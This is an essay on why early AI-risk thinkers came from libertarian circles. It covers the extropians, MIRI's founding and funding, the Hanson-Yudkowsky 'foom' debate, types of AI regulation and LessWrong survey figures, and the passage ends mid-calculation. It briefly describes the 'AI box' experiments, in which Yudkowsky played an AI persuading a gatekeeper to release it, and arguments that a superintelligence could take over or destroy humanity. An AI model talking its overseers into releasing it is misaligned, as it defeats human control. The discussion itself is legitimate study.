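# "Libertarian except for AI": the libertarian roots of the rationalist AI-risk community and the case for an exception

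## The "libertarian except for AI" stance and the terms it uses

"Libertarian except for AI" is an informal name for the view that governments should leave most of life alone but should strongly restrict, or even halt, the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. A shorter label is "the AI exception". Several of the people who first argued that AI could wipe out humanity came from circles that distrusted the state, including the extropians, a technology-loving movement of the 1990s, and the readers of a few economics blogs. Some of them now ask for stricter controls than governments place on almost any civilian technology.

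Eliezer Yudkowsky is the clearest example. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that, according to The Decoder's *"If anyone builds it, everyone dies," researchers warn*, has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. His essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) begins with a quotation from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who said that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky read it as a child and learned from it that "Government is violence." He still counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after Robert Heinlein, a science-fiction novelist whom many libertarians grew up reading. But he calls for a law that would forbid developers to push AI capabilities much further and would gather the world's AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models,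 into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. He writes that it would be beneath him "to pretend that this is not an invocation of force."

Yudkowsky has long disliked ordinary regulation, and his objections are specific. In an older interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky answered that a test for libertarians is whether they first think of laws to pass or laws to repeal when they imagine gaining power. He said he was not "an absolute libertarian", but he mostly listed rules he would loosen. He wanted an unemployed person to be able to drive someone to work for 20 minutes and collect five dollars without losing benefits or filing a form. He also wanted hiring to be as easy as it was in 1900 and copyright to go back to 28 years. For AI he imagined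 a well-paid research project on an island, and he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay the technology for very long. In 2026 he was still complaining that bans on building push up rents, but he had come to support legal controls on AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, puts the stance more casually. In *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), he goes through an article against AI regulation by Peter Goettler, head of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He says the article pastes together Cato's usual arguments against regulation, which he grants "in most contexts are mostly correct", and explains why he thinks they fail for AI. In the same issue, he makes fun of people who hate safety rules but want one exception. His example is Matt Parlmer, who is usually wary of new safety regulation but wanted a mandate that the model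 controlling a robot run on the robot itself or over a physical tether, because the robot might crush a toddler during a 20-second network delay. Mowshowitz also opposes most regulation and wants an exception, but he finds it funny when someone's exception leaves out "creating artificial minds smarter than ourselves".

The joke can also be used against the rationalists. If nearly everyone who dislikes regulation makes an exception, usually for the danger they have thought about most, a critic can fairly ask whether AI is just the rationalists' pet exception.

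The usual libertarian complaints about regulators apply to AI as much as to any other product. Officials know too little, companies lobby them, and agencies rarely give up a power once they have it. If a city cannot sensibly regulate taxis or housing, why would a government, let alone a treaty body, do better with a technology that its own makers barely understand? The stance also gives libertarians unusual allies. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* observes that left-wing politicians are now more likely to advocate moratoria on AI development, while the Trump administration has mostly left the industry alone.

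### The political labels and the communities

Libertarians want the state to do little more than protect people and property, and they presume that regulation does more harm than good. Rights-based libertarians hold that people own themselves and their property, and that nobody, including a government, may use force against someone who has not used it first. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known statement of this view. Consequentialist libertarians think that markets usually produce better results than officials do, and the economist Milton Friedman argued largely in this way. Anarcho-capitalists want no state at all and would have private firms sell protection and settle disputes.

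A libertarian's reasons for being one affect what they must show to justify an exception for AI. A consequentialist only has to conclude that restricting AI would do more good than harm. Someone who reasons from rights has to show that building a dangerous model wrongs other people even before it hurts anyone. An anarcho-capitalist who accepts that argument also has to explain who would enforce a ban without a state.

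Classical liberals, like libertarians, favour markets and limited government, but they accept more state functions, such as public infrastructure or a basic safety net. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, the policy writer Dean Ball says that he thinks with classical liberalism but loves with conservatism, and that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". "Almost" leaves room for an exception, though a much narrower one than Yudkowsky's.

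The rationalist community is the network of readers and writers around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Its members try to reason better, often using probability theory, and have long discussed AI. It has no membership list, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Raskin in *Interview with Nate Soares* that being part of it is "mostly a question of who your friends are". Many of its members are not libertarians.

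Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It focused largely on global poverty and health at first, and later put a good deal of money into AI safety. It overlaps with the rationalist community but is distinct from it.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and the ordinary range of human intelligence. Transhumanists tend to be impatient with regulators because they think regulation keeps cures from sick people. This makes it more surprising that some of them want to stop AI, which might provide those cures.

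### Existential risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The case that AI poses one starts with how engineers build it. They write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the AI behaves as they want, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Several companies hope to build superintelligence, which is AI that outdoes people at every intellectual task. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building it would end in human extinction. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets out the book's three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent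 this will fail. The second premise does not require the AI to hate people, just as a builder can flatten an anthill without hating ants. Engineers also normally learn by failing and trying again, but the first serious failure with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to try again.

Many people who have read the argument are unconvinced. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and found the matter open. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead. Soares told Raskin that he would change his mind if an AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks were left running for five years and people were still alive at the end. On his own view,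 nobody should run that test. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much evidence a government should have before it acts, when the most decisive evidence would come too late to use.

### Three ideas from economics

An externality is a harm that an activity does to people who did not agree to it and are not compensated. When someone smokes at a bus stop, everyone else waiting there breathes the smoke. Yudkowsky also uses cigarettes as an example when he sorts products by whom they endanger. If a product endangers only willing, informed customers, his strong default is to leave the decision to them and the company. If it may kill somebody standing nearby, cities or countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for treaties, and he puts superintelligence in this category.

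A person or company is judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it might cause, so the threat of being sued deters it too little. For example, an uninsured driver with no savings knows that a victim who won a million dollars in court would have nothing to collect. This is an awkward case for libertarians, who often prefer lawsuits after the fact to rules in advance. The problem becomes extreme with AI, because no company, however rich, could compensate for a catastrophe that killed millions, and no one would be left to sue after an extinction.

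Public choice is the economic study of officials, voters and lobbyists as self-interested actors. Critics of the state often use it to explain why regulation goes wrong. Suppose a city considers capping the number of taxi licences, which would earn each existing owner thousands a year and cost each passenger a little more per ride. The owners hire a lobbyist and fill the hearing, the passengers don't attend, and the city passes the cap, giving safety as the reason.

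People who hold the AI exception tend to accept both the textbook reasons for a state to step in (externalities and judgment-proof actors) and the textbook reason to expect it to do so badly (public choice). This makes their position harder to defend than general support for regulation.

### What "regulation" covers

A good deal of the argument over AI regulation is confused because the word covers measures that have little in common.

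The lightest kind of regulation is a reporting duty. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that without such reports, the regulator might not know that a model is dangerous. The duty itself doesn't stop anyone from building anything, but it still has opponents. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* Ball complains that it is "all too easy to lay on yet another disclosure form", and that forms and impact assessments pile up until they choke an economy. This objection can apply even where each form is reasonable.

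Compute thresholds and licences reach further. A compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended the bill in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* by pointing out how few people it affected. A company training a giant model would have had to test it for catastrophic abilities, such as helping to make nuclear weapons. After that, outsiders could retrain the model as they liked without further tests. The company could also still release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run or alter, because it had to be able to shut down only the copies in its own possession.

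Mowshowitz uses the same feature of thresholds to answer the charge that regulation favours big firms. He agrees that it does in most industries, but finds the charge bizarre when a rule applies only to big firms.

Developers above a threshold like this one take on duties but don't need permission. Under a licensing system they would, as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. Moving from a threshold to licensing may be a small change. *Aaron Levie on current implicit AI regulation* (Society Speaks, 2026) excerpts a June 2026 post in which Levie, who runs the software company Box, wrote that the United States already had "de facto AI regulation". He saw no obvious reason why models above a certain capability or training size would not need government review before release from then on.

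An internationally enforced halt would forbid anyone, anywhere, to build AI beyond a certain point. Yudkowsky first proposed this to a wide audience in Time magazine in 2023. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for shutting down all the large computer clusters, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". If a country built a secret datacentre in defiance of the treaty and diplomacy failed, he would have the treaty powers destroy it with conventional weapons. He insists that the halt be international because he thinks a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built next door. He also thinks partial measures would not save a proportionate share of people. If a government shut down 5% of AI research, he argues, everyone would still die, only slightly later.

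So a person can accept almost any combination of these measures and reject the rest. A classical liberal might welcome incident reports but fear that a worldwide halt would lead to tyranny. Someone versed in public choice theory might instead prefer a flat ban to an agency with discretion, because lobbyists would have less room to influence a ban. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock cite Adam Thierer as a libertarian who would leave AI largely to the market. They also warn that strict precaution in one country may push development to places with less oversight. That is a much stronger objection to a strict national licence than to a treaty that binds every country, if such a treaty is possible.

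Most AI laws that legislators propose govern particular uses, such as screening job applicants, where an algorithm might discriminate, so they fit none of these types. Ball opposes new laws on algorithmic discrimination. Mowshowitz says that people worried about extinction warn against targeting uses at all. They fear what a model can do, and a company can train a dangerous model that is never used in hiring.

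## From extropians and economics blogs to the first AI-risk organisation

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that later became MIRI, grew out of an internet mailing list for extropians. Extropianism was a strand of transhumanism that took shape in the late 1980s around Max More, a British-born philosopher living in California. He used "extropy" as a measure of intelligence, energy, vitality and opportunity, which extropians wanted to increase. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), he listed five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order.

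### More's principle of spontaneous order

A spontaneous order is one that nobody designed, such as a language, or the path people wear across a field because each takes the shortest way. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets are orders of this kind and that planners cannot match them. More similarly wrote that prices carry more information than any person or organisation could collect, so extropians had "no use for the technocratic idea of central control". He listed democracy alongside feudalism among the systems that people were leaving behind, on the way to a society of independent agents who coordinate through trade. He had already argued in *Order Without Orderers* (1991) that transhumanists, who mean to remake the human condition, will cause enormous social changes and should accept spontaneous order as a constraint on how they pursue their goals.

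Much of this conflicts with the AI exception. More wrote that extropians would resist anyone who used the state to decide for other people which self-experiments were safe. He rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole", and complained about environmentalists who issue "irresponsible doomsday predictions". But his argument about safety applies to risks that people take with their own bodies and minds, and someone who builds a superintelligence puts everyone at risk. An extropian could therefore have accepted a ban on superintelligence without abandoning that argument, but it would have been harder to reconcile the ban with More's rejection of coercion for the common good.

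More's reading list also mixes politics and technology. Its first ten books include David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a defence of anarcho-capitalism, and Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. They also include Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, on nanotechnology, and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, on robots that surpass people.

In *Re: The Extropian Principles* (August 1996), More told the mailing list that he would drop the clause on spontaneous order, because most people found the term hard to understand and it seemed to imply that extropians liked every spontaneous order, whatever its results. He planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership", which is if anything a more libertarian term. In *Principles of Extropy* (2003), however, the corresponding principle was "Open Society", and More had toned down the economics throughout. He now credited "an effective economic system"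 with encouraging conservation and innovation, rather than "the market price system" as he had in 1996. He thought people could pursue extropian goals in many types of open society, though he was still "leery of coercive political solutions". This position is closer to classical liberalism than to Friedman's anarcho-capitalism.

Members never fully agreed about the politics. In a message that More quoted in *RE: The Extropian Principles* (1996), the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg pointed out that spontaneous order also had implications for AI and medicine, but that its social meaning seemed to draw the most posts. In a 2011 thread, *Call To Libertarians*, one participant assumed from the day's discussion that extropianism was not libertarian at all, and another replied with an outline of libertarian principles.

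The extropians' mailing list probably mattered more than their creed. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, who include Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Drexler. Wei Dai, Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, whose work on digital money prepared the way for Bitcoin, were also members. Tabarrok (2023), in *a double feature on the extropians*, describes the group as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians" and says that it still influences rationalism and EA. People who later became famous are a poor sample of the membership, so they reveal little about an ordinary subscriber's politics.

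For two weeks in September 1998, members argued about the singularity. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used this word for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, past which he thought nobody could forecast. Hanson kept fifteen of the posts on his university website. In one, Finney (1998) examined the idea that posthumans will be as far beyond people as people are beyond insects, which would make prediction hopeless. The members treated superintelligence as a practical subject when few others did.

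### From hurrying AI along to making it safe

Yudkowsky was one of the most impatient. In March 1999 he launched a separate mailing list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about. Its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), sets the aim of doing so "as fast as possible" and restricts discussion to specific efforts and immediate choices. On the first day of 2000 he announced a long strategy document to the extropians in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000). He proposed using open-source AI development to start an AI industry, with 2010 as the target date if work began soon. SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI and existential risk, followed a month later. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale of how alarming people find ideas about the future. He wrote that level four "can get you burned at the stake", whereas level one is met with enthusiasm.

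Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met through the Extropians list, and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" shows that the founders were thinking about safety, but the Institute's purpose was to build such an AI. That September another extropian, Natasha Vita-More, asked whether the Institute meant to study the singularity or to "exercise a belief system". In *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...* (2000) Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence", and added that time was valuable.

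Yudkowsky changed his mind over the next three years. According to Timelines, he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Building AI quickly and letting it sort out the rest would be the best policy if greater intelligence brought better morals, but might be the worst thing anyone could do if it didn't. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes his 2001 self as retreating from the old view a step at a time, finding new justifications for the same plan whenever somebody challenged it. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final break to 2003. On his website he asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

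Meanwhile the Institute gradually moved away from programming. It launched a programming language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran the first "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI that tries to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He won the first two, the second against David McFadzean, who had administered the Extropians list.

But the plan was still for a small private group, with no government involvement, to build a safe superintelligence before anyone careless built one. From 2007 the organisation's official purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI, and as late as 2013 it allowed the organisation to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence" if necessary. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the staff in February 2011. According to his notes (Karnofsky, 2011), they expected that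 a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. He suggested that they prove their ability with something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. They were reluctant, because publishing knowledge that helped people to build general AI could work against their mission.

### Peter Thiel's money

Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, began funding the Institute about five years after it started. Timelines records that he matched donations up to $100,000 from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, and that the fundraiser reached the full amount. He joined the board of advisors in the fundraiser's last week. In May 2007 he backed a further matching challenge of $400,000, reported in Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). Donors can end up giving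 less than they offer in a matching challenge. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the Institute's tax filings, shows $125,000 from Thiel for 2007, alongside $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The reviewer had expected a broad base of small donors but found that the Institute relied heavily on a few large ones.

The Institute depended on Thiel most around 2010. Staff told Karnofsky that $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the previous year came from Thiel, or between a third and a half. He kept giving until 2015. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000, almost the same as that of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

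Thiel's reasons were partly economic. In *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview with Ronald Bailey for Reason at the Institute's 2007 conference, he called himself "a rather staunch libertarian" and said that he gave to causes that markets had no mechanism to fund because their benefits were thinly spread and decades away. Bailey also asked him about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had urged humanity to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel thought Joy was "not even wrong". He argued that if virtuous people gave up these technologies, wicked people would develop them, and that only "a totalitarian world-state" could stop everyone. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard".

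So in 2007 Thiel, the Institute's best-known donor, already held the main libertarian objection to the policy that Yudkowsky now supports. In lectures that Reason's *Peter Thiel* (2025) describes, he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Fortune (2026) observes that this language turns a policy disagreement into a cosmic one. But Thiel's underlying argument is still the one he gave Bailey, while Yudkowsky has changed his position.

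### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and George Mason University

Hanson is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, whose economics department is unusually friendly to free markets. James Buchanan, who won a Nobel prize for his part in founding public choice, taught there. Several of Hanson's colleagues became popular bloggers in the 2000s. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok started Marginal Revolution in 2003, and Bryan Caplan, a libertarian close to anarcho-capitalism, wrote for EconLog. Readers of these blogs got used to economists asking who gains from a rule and answering that it was often the regulated industry.

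In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about why people believe false things. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost from the start and found that he could write much faster in a blog format. In February 2009 he used his posts there to start a new site, LessWrong, and that April he finished the long series of essays on reasoning and AI that rationalists call the Sequences. The Institute valued the site partly for recruitment. By its own account, quoted in Timelines, many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first discovered the Institute through LessWrong. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan, who was on More's reading list in 1996, mocked the scene in his 2010 novel *Zendegi*, which features a website named Overpowering Falsehood and a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project.

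A reader who came for the economics would therefore have found the argument about AI on the same page. Readers of libertarian blogs could plausibly have come to worry about AI this way, but people already worried about AI could also have picked up libertarian ideas there, and we can't tell from the blogs alone which was more common.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how advanced AI would arrive. Both assumed that AI would eventually transform the world, and both were sympathetic to markets. They disagreed about whether one AI could pull far ahead of everything else. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means the sudden leap Yudkowsky expected.

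Hanson reasoned from economic history. In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), he considers whether a venture capitalist should invest in a company that claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another, and that says it can come to outcompete everyone by developing them in private. Hanson accepts that tools improve one another, as when better computers help engineers design better computers, but he argues that these cycles usually run out quickly. He writes that no more than three such "storms" in all of human history have had a large and lasting effect on the world's growth rate. He also thought that the gains tend to spread, since a firm with one excellent tool still has to buy most of what it needs from others. He therefore expected many AIs of roughly comparable ability, which would trade with people and with each other under ordinary property and contract law.

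Yudkowsky thought that economic history was the wrong guide because the human brain had stayed about the same throughout it. An AI that could do AI research would be improving itself, and each gain would make it better at finding the next one. It might go from unimpressive to far beyond humanity in weeks or less. He pointed to evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that went to the moon. A single project could then have a system that surpassed every rival and institution.

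The disagreement had political stakes, even though neither man was asking for a law. Property rights and contracts protect people only while no party can defy all the others combined. A very rich man has to honour his contracts because courts and police can make him. If Hanson was right, the same would hold for an advanced AI or its owner, and a libertarian could treat AI much like other industries. On Yudkowsky's view, there might soon be no court that could enforce anything against the leading system. Someone who admired markets as much as Hanson did could therefore still conclude that markets would not survive to help.

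Neither had much data. Hanson's three storms are a tiny sample, and Yudkowsky's case from evolution rests on a single species. Several companies now compete to build advanced AI, which looks more like Hanson's picture than one secret project. But Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about what happens once AI can do most of the research, so competition before that point does not refute it.

Hanson's *My Politics* (2026) suggests another source of disagreement. He writes that "we've had way too much govt intervention for most purposes". He would privatise most criminal law and let capitalism run far more of life, perhaps including governments. But he says he isn't "especially into liberty", democracy or immigration, except as means to other things. That makes him a consequentialist, and he may not be a libertarian if the word requires some attachment to liberty. He values future AIs as humanity's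 "main descendants" and expects them to overpower and disagree with their ancestors, as descendants usually do. He worries that crude attempts to align them could block useful evolution.

Hanson also asked five language models which existing groups would make good allies for him. Their top two were rationalism and effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The models also ranked him as stranger than at least 99.5% of people. The exercise was more a game than a measurement, but the pair of allies seems about right. Hanson shares the rationalists' methods and subject matter, but not Yudkowsky's horror at a future that belongs to machines. Even if he and Yudkowsky agreed about how fast AI would improve, they might still disagree about what to do.

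### Early figures from other backgrounds

Some people warned about powerful AI before the extropians or independently of them. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it stayed docile enough to tell them how to control it. Joy called for relinquishment in 2000, when Yudkowsky was still trying to speed AI up. In 2009, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, which introduced the subject to students who had never heard of the extropians.

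Even the Institute was politically mixed. Ben Goertzel, its director of research from 2007 to 2010, had criticised extropian politics in *The Extropian Creed*, which described the outlook as roughly "libertarian transhumanism". He was disturbed by an exchange in which Moravec dismissed the social effects of robots, saying people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket" anyway. He is only a partial counterexample, because his work at the Institute was limited to OpenCog, an open-source AI project.

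Bostrom fits the account of libertarian roots less well than his place on the Extropians list suggests. He became an Oxford philosopher, and in 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of any politics. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with ancient burial rites and the general human wish for new capacities, neither of which comes from free-market economics.

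EA had different origins. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to give a tenth of their income to fight poverty. They drew on Peter Singer, a utilitarian who had stood for the Australian Greens. Karnofsky agreed in 2011 that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he doubted that the Institute had the right team and would not endorse it. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he went on to lead, later gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations". Its grants to MIRI now total $15.9 million, according to MIRI's list, nearly ten times Thiel's. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) adds a gift of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to the Democratic Party. MIRI's biggest funders are not libertarians, and anyone who infers its politics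 from its funders has to account for that.

### Why libertarians were there early

Shared forums explain much of the overlap between libertarianism and the early AI-risk community. The Institute's founders met on the Extropians list, announced their plans there and later recruited through a blog that began as an offshoot of Hanson's. The network was so small that a few friendships could have shaped the field's politics, whether or not libertarian ideas had any logical connection to concern about AI.

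Thiel's donations kept the Institute going in lean years, but they explain less about Yudkowsky's views on AI than Thiel's critics might suppose. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about AI by 2003, well before the first matched donation. When he publicly called for a worldwide shutdown in 2023, Thiel had not funded MIRI for eight years.

These people also liked ideas that others found ridiculous. More's reading list covers cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, and Hanson still thinks it "looks nice". Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* describes an evening at which Thiel asked wealthy guests to support the Institute and other groups, including an anti-ageing foundation and the Seasteading Institute, which promotes new communities at sea. Someone who doesn't mind being laughed at for one of these ideas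 will probably consider the others. But plenty of Marxists and mystics also enjoy unpopular ideas, so this taste doesn't explain why the early AI worriers leaned towards free markets.

Habits of thought from economics offer a better explanation. Economists ask what an agent will do given its goals and options, without assuming that it means well, and Yudkowsky came to think about AI in much the same way. Thiel's reason for donating, that nobody can profit from a benefit spread over all of humanity, is also textbook economics. But Hanson, the only professional economist in the debate, used the same training to argue that no single AI would take over. Economics may have interested these people in the question without determining their answer.

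Technological optimism seems to explain the timing best. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible or centuries away has no reason to worry about it. The extropians expected enormous changes within decades, and More named artificial intelligence among the technologies that would bring them. Thiel told Bailey that people can easily imagine a changed climate, but that when it comes to computers running the world "there's just no imagination at all". In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that superintelligence was possible and might come soon, and he still believed this after he stopped assuming it would be good.

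## What community surveys show about political identity

Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong readers in most years since 2009. One of its questions asks readers which political label fits them best. Scott Alexander wrote up the first census in *Survey Results* (2009). Libertarians were the largest group, with 62 of the 138 people whose politics he could classify. Some respondents sent manifestos instead, which he said he couldn't analyze statistically.

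Liberals or social democrats came first in most later years. Even in 2009, liberals and socialists together outnumbered libertarians by 70 to 62.

| Year | Respondents | Chose a label | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democrat | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 138 | 44.9% | 38.4% | 12.3% | Alexander sorted unclear answers by hand |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 1,053 | 33.4% | 35.7% | 27.5% | Five labels, including "Socialist" |
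| 2012 | 1,195 | 1,155 | 31.1% | 37.0% | 28.2% | Same five labels |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 1,456 | 26.0% | 28.6% | 40.2% | "Social Democratic" replaced "Socialist" |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 1,515 | 28.7% | 14.3% | 24.0% | Longer list of labels |
| 2022 | 186 | 165 | 33.9% | 27.3% | 23.0% | Longer list, with a write-in option |
| 2023 | 558 | 493 | 25.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% | Longer list, write-ins in a separate question |
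| 2024 | 279 | 258 | 27.5% | 36.4% | 20.5% | As in 2023 |

Each percentage is a share of the people who chose a label. *2011 Survey Results* and *2014 Survey Results* also counted people who skipped the question, so their figures for libertarians are slightly lower, at 32.3% and 25.2%. The 2016 row is the least comparable because it comes from a table of charitable giving in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four*, combines left-libertarians with libertarians, and counts progressives as liberals.

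Small changes in wording can matter a lot. When the organisers replaced "Socialist" with "Social Democratic" in 2014 but kept the same description, the new label drew about eight percentage points from the liberals. The balance between libertarians and everyone to their left hardly changed.

### Why the libertarian share fell after 2009

Between 2009 and 2011 the libertarian share fell from 45% to 33%, and the socialist share more than doubled. The survey's wording may explain part of these changes. One reader, a libertarian socialist, ticked "socialist" in 2011 because the examples next to the labels showed that "libertarian" meant the free-market kind. Without the examples, the reader would have ticked "libertarian".

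Newcomers probably explain more, since the 2011 census had over six times as many respondents. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* analysed 822 of the responses using three measures of involvement: karma (the points users give each other's posts), how much of Yudkowsky's Sequences people had read, and how long they had been around. More involved people were more often libertarian and less often socialist. But almost all of this came from how long they had been around, and the other two measures had no statistically significant link to politics. The commenter guessed that the old-timers shared the outlook of Overcoming Bias, "a relatively libertarian blog", where LessWrong began.

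This fits the site's history fairly well. Libertarians were there at the start, and people with other politics joined later. Reading hundreds of pages of Yudkowsky's writing doesn't seem to have made many of the newcomers libertarian.

The same commenter suggested that LessWrong had probably gained more non-Americans, who were more likely to be socialists. Later data count against this. The organiser of the 2023 census looked only at Americans, in that year and several earlier ones, and found more social democrats and fewer libertarians. The organiser was surprised enough to check the query for a mistake.

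### What people meant by "libertarian"

About 120 people answered a smaller poll, held after the 2011 census, that had more detailed descriptions. The most popular choice was "Left libertarian, moderate non-US liberal, or 'liberaltarian'", with 37 people. Only 11 chose "Anarcho-capitalist or minarchist". A minarchist wants a state that runs the police, the courts and the army and does little else, so these 11 are the closest to libertarians in the strict sense.

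All 11 in the strict group had ticked "libertarian" on the census. Of the 37 moderates, 14 had ticked "libertarian" and 15 "liberal", so moderates slightly outnumbered the strict group among self-described libertarians. The poll was tiny, and its most popular option was broad, since a moderate European liberal may have no libertarian leanings. But the almost even split suggests that two people with much the same views could easily have chosen different labels on the census.

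The later censuses support the same conclusion. In 2014, when the list of labels was longer, 192 people chose "left-libertarian" and 164 chose plain "libertarian". In 2016 the numbers were 245 and 190. Many of the census's libertarians may therefore be closer to classical liberals, or to what Yudkowsky calls a "liberaltarian", than to people who want to abolish most of the state. In 2014, 41 people identified as futarchists, who favour Hanson's proposal that voters should choose a country's goals and betting markets should choose the policies to reach them.

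Few respondents belonged to the Libertarian Party. In both 2014 and 2016, 26 were registered with it, compared with 221 registered Democrats in 2014 and 358 in 2016. A little over half of the 2014 respondents lived in the United States. If libertarians were as likely as other respondents to live there, about 200 of them did, and roughly one in eight of those had joined the party. This is only weak evidence that the rest were lukewarm about libertarianism, because some states don't register voters by party and a committed libertarian may see no point in joining a party that almost never wins.

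Answers about particular policies are more informative. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the average respondent wanted slightly lower taxes (2.7 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 means higher) and a slightly lower minimum wage (2.8). But support for a basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, averaged 3.7 out of 5, and no more than about a quarter of people opposed it. A third of those who chose a label that year were libertarians, so some libertarians were probably neutral or in favour. A basic income doesn't fit a minimal state, though the free-market economist Milton Friedman proposed something similar.

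Distrust of government also went well beyond the people who called themselves libertarians. In the 2023 census, the average response to "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits" was 2.0 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). At least three quarters of people were neutral or disagreed, although only a quarter of those who chose a label were libertarians. The average was higher, at 2.8, for a statement that regulations make financial markets work well and fairly. Many liberals and social democrats on LessWrong evidently doubt officials' judgement too, so even their calls for governments to control AI need some explaining.

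### The drop from 2022 to 2023

In 2022, 56 of the 165 people who chose a label were libertarians, or 33.9%. In 2023 it was 124 of 493, or 25.2%. This is a fall of 8.8 points in about a year. If both censuses had been random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference would have been

1.96 × √(0.339 × 0.661 / 165 + 0.252 × 0.748 / 493) ≈ 0.082

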